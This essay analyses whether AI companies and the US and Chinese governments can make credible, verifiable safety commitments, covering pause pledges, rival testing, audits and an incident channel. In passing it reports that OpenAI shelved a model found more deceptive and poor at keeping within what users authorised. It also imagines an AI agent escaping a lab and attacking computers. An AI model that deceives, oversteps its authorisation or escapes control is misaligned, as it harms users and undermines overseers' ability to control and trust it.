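"Highly capable" means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI seems to be doubling the speed of AI progress.

The second commitment resembles a player's strategy in a stag hunt, since Anthropic would hold back if it were confident that its rivals were doing so. The first is less reassuring to a rival, because it would no longer bind Anthropic once the rival caught up. A six-month lead could therefore allow about six months of extra care at most. None of the three requires Anthropic to delay when a competitor is close behind and that competitor's safety work is weak or unknown. The models of capability suggest that the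 pressure to cut corners is greatest in this situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

The OpenAI and Anthropic policies also differ in what happens when a developer doesn't know whether its rivals are careful. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's second commitment applies only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. The table shows how often a developer following each rule would hold back. It assumes that each rival has an even chance of being careful, independently of the others, and that the developer learns the truth about each rival either 30 per cent of the time or always.

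| Rivals and evidence | Holds back only if all rivals are shown to be careful | Holds back unless a rival is shown to be careless |
|---|---|---|
| One rival, truth emerges 30% of the time | 15% | 85% |
| One rival, truth always emerges | 50% | 50% |
| Three rivals, truth emerges 30% of the time | 0.3% | 61% |
| Three rivals, truth always emerges | 13% | 13% |

So verification would make the Anthropic rule bind more often and give a developer following the OpenAI rule more excuses to relax. This is a simplification, because OpenAI says only that it "may" adjust, Anthropic has other reasons to be careful, and rivals could change their conduct. A competitor that wanted Anthropic to slow down would gain by being careful and proving it, but the OpenAI rule would give a careless competitor no such reason to reform. Anthropic hopes its rule will encourage rivals in this way, but admits that it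 often won't have enough information to tell whether a commitment applies.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised more before it announced a rewritten policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first policy, published in September 2023, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The pledge was never quite unconditional, and the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

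Anthropic's stated reason for easing its safety restrictions is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

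As in the LessWrong model, this reasoning is sound for a company that is certain its rivals will race. But Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" and only looks likely enough to prepare for. The company changed its policy because of a forecast about its rivals, and it does not cite any rival whose actions had already compelled the change. If those rivals were making the same forecast about Anthropic, both sides could end up in the bad equilibrium without either acting recklessly.

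Critics worried mostly about what the decision did to promises in general. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't. The Wall Street Journal had attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation he considered oversimplified but not wrong.

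A pledge to pause reassures rivals only if they expect it to last until the dangerous moment, and Anthropic gave up its pledge before then. The critics have a point here whether or not Anthropic's reasons were good. Rivals will presumably put less trust in the next pledge, whoever makes it. But a pledge that Anthropic privately expected to abandon would have given rivals false assurance, and a narrower promise that it is willing to keep may be more useful to them. Nobody can say whether the old pledge would have held, because Anthropic never had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

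### How much of a promise outsiders can see

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

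These scores measure what the companies had disclosed, which may differ from what they had done. A company has good reasons not to disclose its security measures, so one that scored zero could have been careless or discreet. A competitor reading the same public record would also have had trouble telling which. The scores are therefore a better guide to how much assurance rivals could get from public promises than to how often companies break them.

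Anthropic now discloses more than it used to. It promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it decides that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. Outsiders would then learn of the risks fairly quickly, though the 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches that decision. It will also show the full reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object if the public version were misleading.

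About once a year, Anthropic will hire a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy, but not whether the results were safe. If a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the missing parts and publish an opinion. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, but Anthropic chooses them, with the approval of a trust that helps govern the company. These reviews are closer to verification than a bare promise is, but they aren't verification between rivals, because no competitor has agreed to the procedure or can start an inspection, and because Anthropic can revise the policy at any time, as it has done four times since February.

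### Testing each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to examining each other in a joint exercise in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Each company reported some results that favoured the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

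Each company ran the tests itself, so the evidence was verifiable, but it covered only finished products. Neither company learned how carefully the other was handling its unreleased models, which matter most in a race. Neither is known to have delayed or changed a release because of what it found about the other.

The access was also voluntary. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing. An agreement that relied on such tests would need rules for disputes between the two companies.

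### Mythos Preview and the response to it

When Anthropic disclosed on 7 April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help those responsible for the software fix them. Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview, Ding reports, and shortly afterwards OpenAI expanded its own programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools.

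Anthropic's claim was unusually easy to believe because the software's owners could confirm the flaws themselves and because Anthropic gave up revenue by withholding a saleable model. Altman's remark suggests that even credible evidence of a danger can leave a rival's motives for publicising it in doubt. As in Ding's model, competitors could infer from the warning that Anthropic was ahead, and Anthropic gave them more reason to think so by including a summary of Mythos Preview's performance. OpenAI could have accepted every technical detail and still concluded that Anthropic was ahead rather than that both companies should slow down.

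OpenAI's trusted-access programme had been running since February, so Anthropic's disclosure can't have inspired it. Its expansion may have been a response to the disclosure, an attempt to win the same customers, or something OpenAI had already planned. It could also have been both a precaution and a competitive move, since restricting dangerous tools to vetted users is also a way of selling them. Whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule is still unknown.

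### Slowing down alone

In the second half of 2026 both companies held back without an agreement, OpenAI first. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had slowed the growth of its models. It had paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Its reasons were a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

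This is some evidence that OpenAI keeps promises nobody can enforce, because its framework requires safeguards during development for a model at that level. The decision also meant accepting delays to its research and running new monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

But a sacrifice is useful as a signal only if the rival can see the sender making it. OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended, so a competitor that would gladly have stopped too couldn't have done so in time unless somebody had told it privately. Rivals could still respond to the run that remained on hold, though they had only OpenAI's word that it was on hold.

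Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to what users had authorised. Rivals could see that OpenAI hadn't released the model, but not whether it had slowed its work internally. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes delay a product over safety, but poor evidence that it will let itself fall behind for long.

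Anthropic followed on 30 November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Competitors can check this themselves, since they would notice a new model on general sale. But such a pause doesn't rule out training, internal use or release to selected customers. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development itself as "both infeasible and undesirable". About a week later, Amodei was backing a global pause on condition that China joined. The two positions are compatible if a pause is worth having only with China's participation, but a rival would have struggled to predict Anthropic's next move from its leader's statements.

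In February, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, but it held back anyway in November. OpenAI slowed down in August, although its framework allows exceptions. The published policies seem to be a weak guide to whether a company will hold back. A rival would learn more by watching what each company does when a new model is nearly ready, but it can't see much of that from outside.

### A common yardstick and outside auditors

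Rivals could interpret each other's restraint more easily if they measured it the same way. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's own scores. A model that gave each correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. On 30 November OpenAI suggested basing limits on this measure. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before its models could pass each threshold.

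Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Perplexity also measures a model's capability and doesn't show how careful its developer is. If a better score meant stricter rules, a laboratory would have a reason to report an older model's score and not disclose the new model. An outsider could prevent a laboratory from faking a submitted model's score by testing the model on text the laboratory had never seen, but this wouldn't reveal a model the laboratory kept back.

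Access to the laboratories could help with that. Anthropic committed in September to admitting independent evaluators, and Amodei wrote that it had begun working with some by November. He added that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the rest of the industry. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, and "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

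The auditors are the most important addition in any of these company episodes, because they would examine several competitors at about the same time. Until now, a company could let outsiders examine it without learning anything about its competitors. But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before anyone has settled what they should check. It also isn't clear how much they will disclose outside the company that hired them. If each auditor reports only to its client, competitors will learn little beyond the fact that an audit took place.

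The most useful result for rivals would be a short public finding on the same few points for all six companies, such as whether each had run the tests it promised. This would be the first real check on what the companies do between releases, but the commitments would still be voluntary, and none of the six companies is Chinese.

### Washington and Beijing

States have promised each other even less than companies have. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already US policy, so the United States gave up nothing. China's agreement was more informative because China had not previously made this statement jointly with the United States. The promise doesn't limit how either country develops AI. A general could rely on an AI system's warning of an attack and still formally control the decision,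 and satellites couldn't show how much the general relied on the warning.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel in statements on 26 September, though China's was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal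 AI agreement.

An incident channel could help without verification if both sides wanted to use it. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American computers, China would want the United States to know that the attack wasn't deliberate, and the United States would want to believe it. The channel is much less useful for an accident that stays inside a laboratory, because the government responsible could stay silent and a report might reveal how advanced its models were. When anthrax escaped from Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials had a telephone line to Washington, but they blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

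By November the channel was still under development. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave no start date and didn't explain how the two governments would handle alerts. He also said they planned to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models and testing them before release. This exchange wouldn't show either side whether the other actually runs the tests, but the two will need a shared understanding of what a good test is before evidence about testing can mean much to either. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 developed a similar shared understanding for nuclear explosions.

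Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, and the two sides gave different accounts of the meeting. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China said AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent went further than either, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Because only the American side has described it, China could act against it and say it never agreed.

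None of these four steps comes with a publicly known way of checking compliance.

| Step | What a rival would need to check | Known means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | How the other side's command systems work in a crisis | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Whether the other side reports every serious incident | None, and no public definition of an incident |
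| Exchange of testing practices, planned in November 2026 | Whether laboratories use the practices they describe | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions, Shenzhen | How the other side's forces use AI | None, and no agreed text |

The United States may not want much more than this. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. An inspection agreement with China wouldn't have to create a global authority, but it would require much more than an exchange of views. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. Officials in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether denying China chips is the reason for proposing coordination.

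It is hard to find a decision that any of these statements has changed. That is no reason to dismiss them, because they are recent and both governments committed to very little. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable. If so, the benefit would come later, when officials who already know each other have something harder to negotiate.

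### Trust or some other reason

A company that holds back after its rival does may have reasons other than trust in that rival. OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to a security incident and a worrying model, and mentioned no competitor. A company may also fear that customers will leave or sue after an accident.

Regulators are increasingly involved. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on the voluntary frameworks, as GovAI describes. OpenAI published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices met such requirements. A company that follows its own safety policy may therefore be doing so to avoid a court fine. In that case, part of its promise has become legally binding, and its compliance tells us little about whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces.

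Companies also compete for staff. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. If he is right, rivals can copy each other's safety work without trusting each other, because they want to hire the same people. This is less likely to work for a long pause, which might lead the most ambitious researchers to go elsewhere, than for practices that applicants admire and that require little sacrifice.

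A single delay is weak evidence that a company trusts its rivals. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a company alarmed by its own model would delay it 60 per cent of the time if it distrusted its rivals and 70 per cent of the time if it trusted them. An observer who initially thought trust and distrust equally likely should, after seeing a delay, be only 54 per cent confident that the company trusted its rivals. Several delays would be stronger evidence only if they had separate causes, and the same few incidents alarmed the whole industry in 2026.

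OpenAI's call for shared limits and Anthropic's pause in releases both became public on 30 November. Neither company could have prepared its announcement after reading the other's that day, but each may have known what the other was planning, or both may have been responding to the same events. An outsider couldn't tell from the timing which of these explanations is right.

Altman's promise in September to follow Anthropic in admitting independent evaluators is the best candidate for a real response to a rival's safety practice. Anthropic acted first and the practice was specific, so imitation is a more likely explanation than coincidence. But OpenAI may have made the promise because it worried about looking worse than its competitor, not because it trusted Anthropic more. However, in the clearest case of a company citing its rivals as a reason, Anthropic said it dropped its pledge because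 of what it expected competitors to do.

Companies' own records may provide better evidence. If Anthropic ever justifies going ahead with a dangerous model partly because other developers' models are dangerous too, its policy requires it to explain what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and how the comparison affected its decision. Its board and the trust would both have to approve. A published explanation, written at the time of the decision, could show what Anthropic believed about its rivals and whether better information would have led it to stop.
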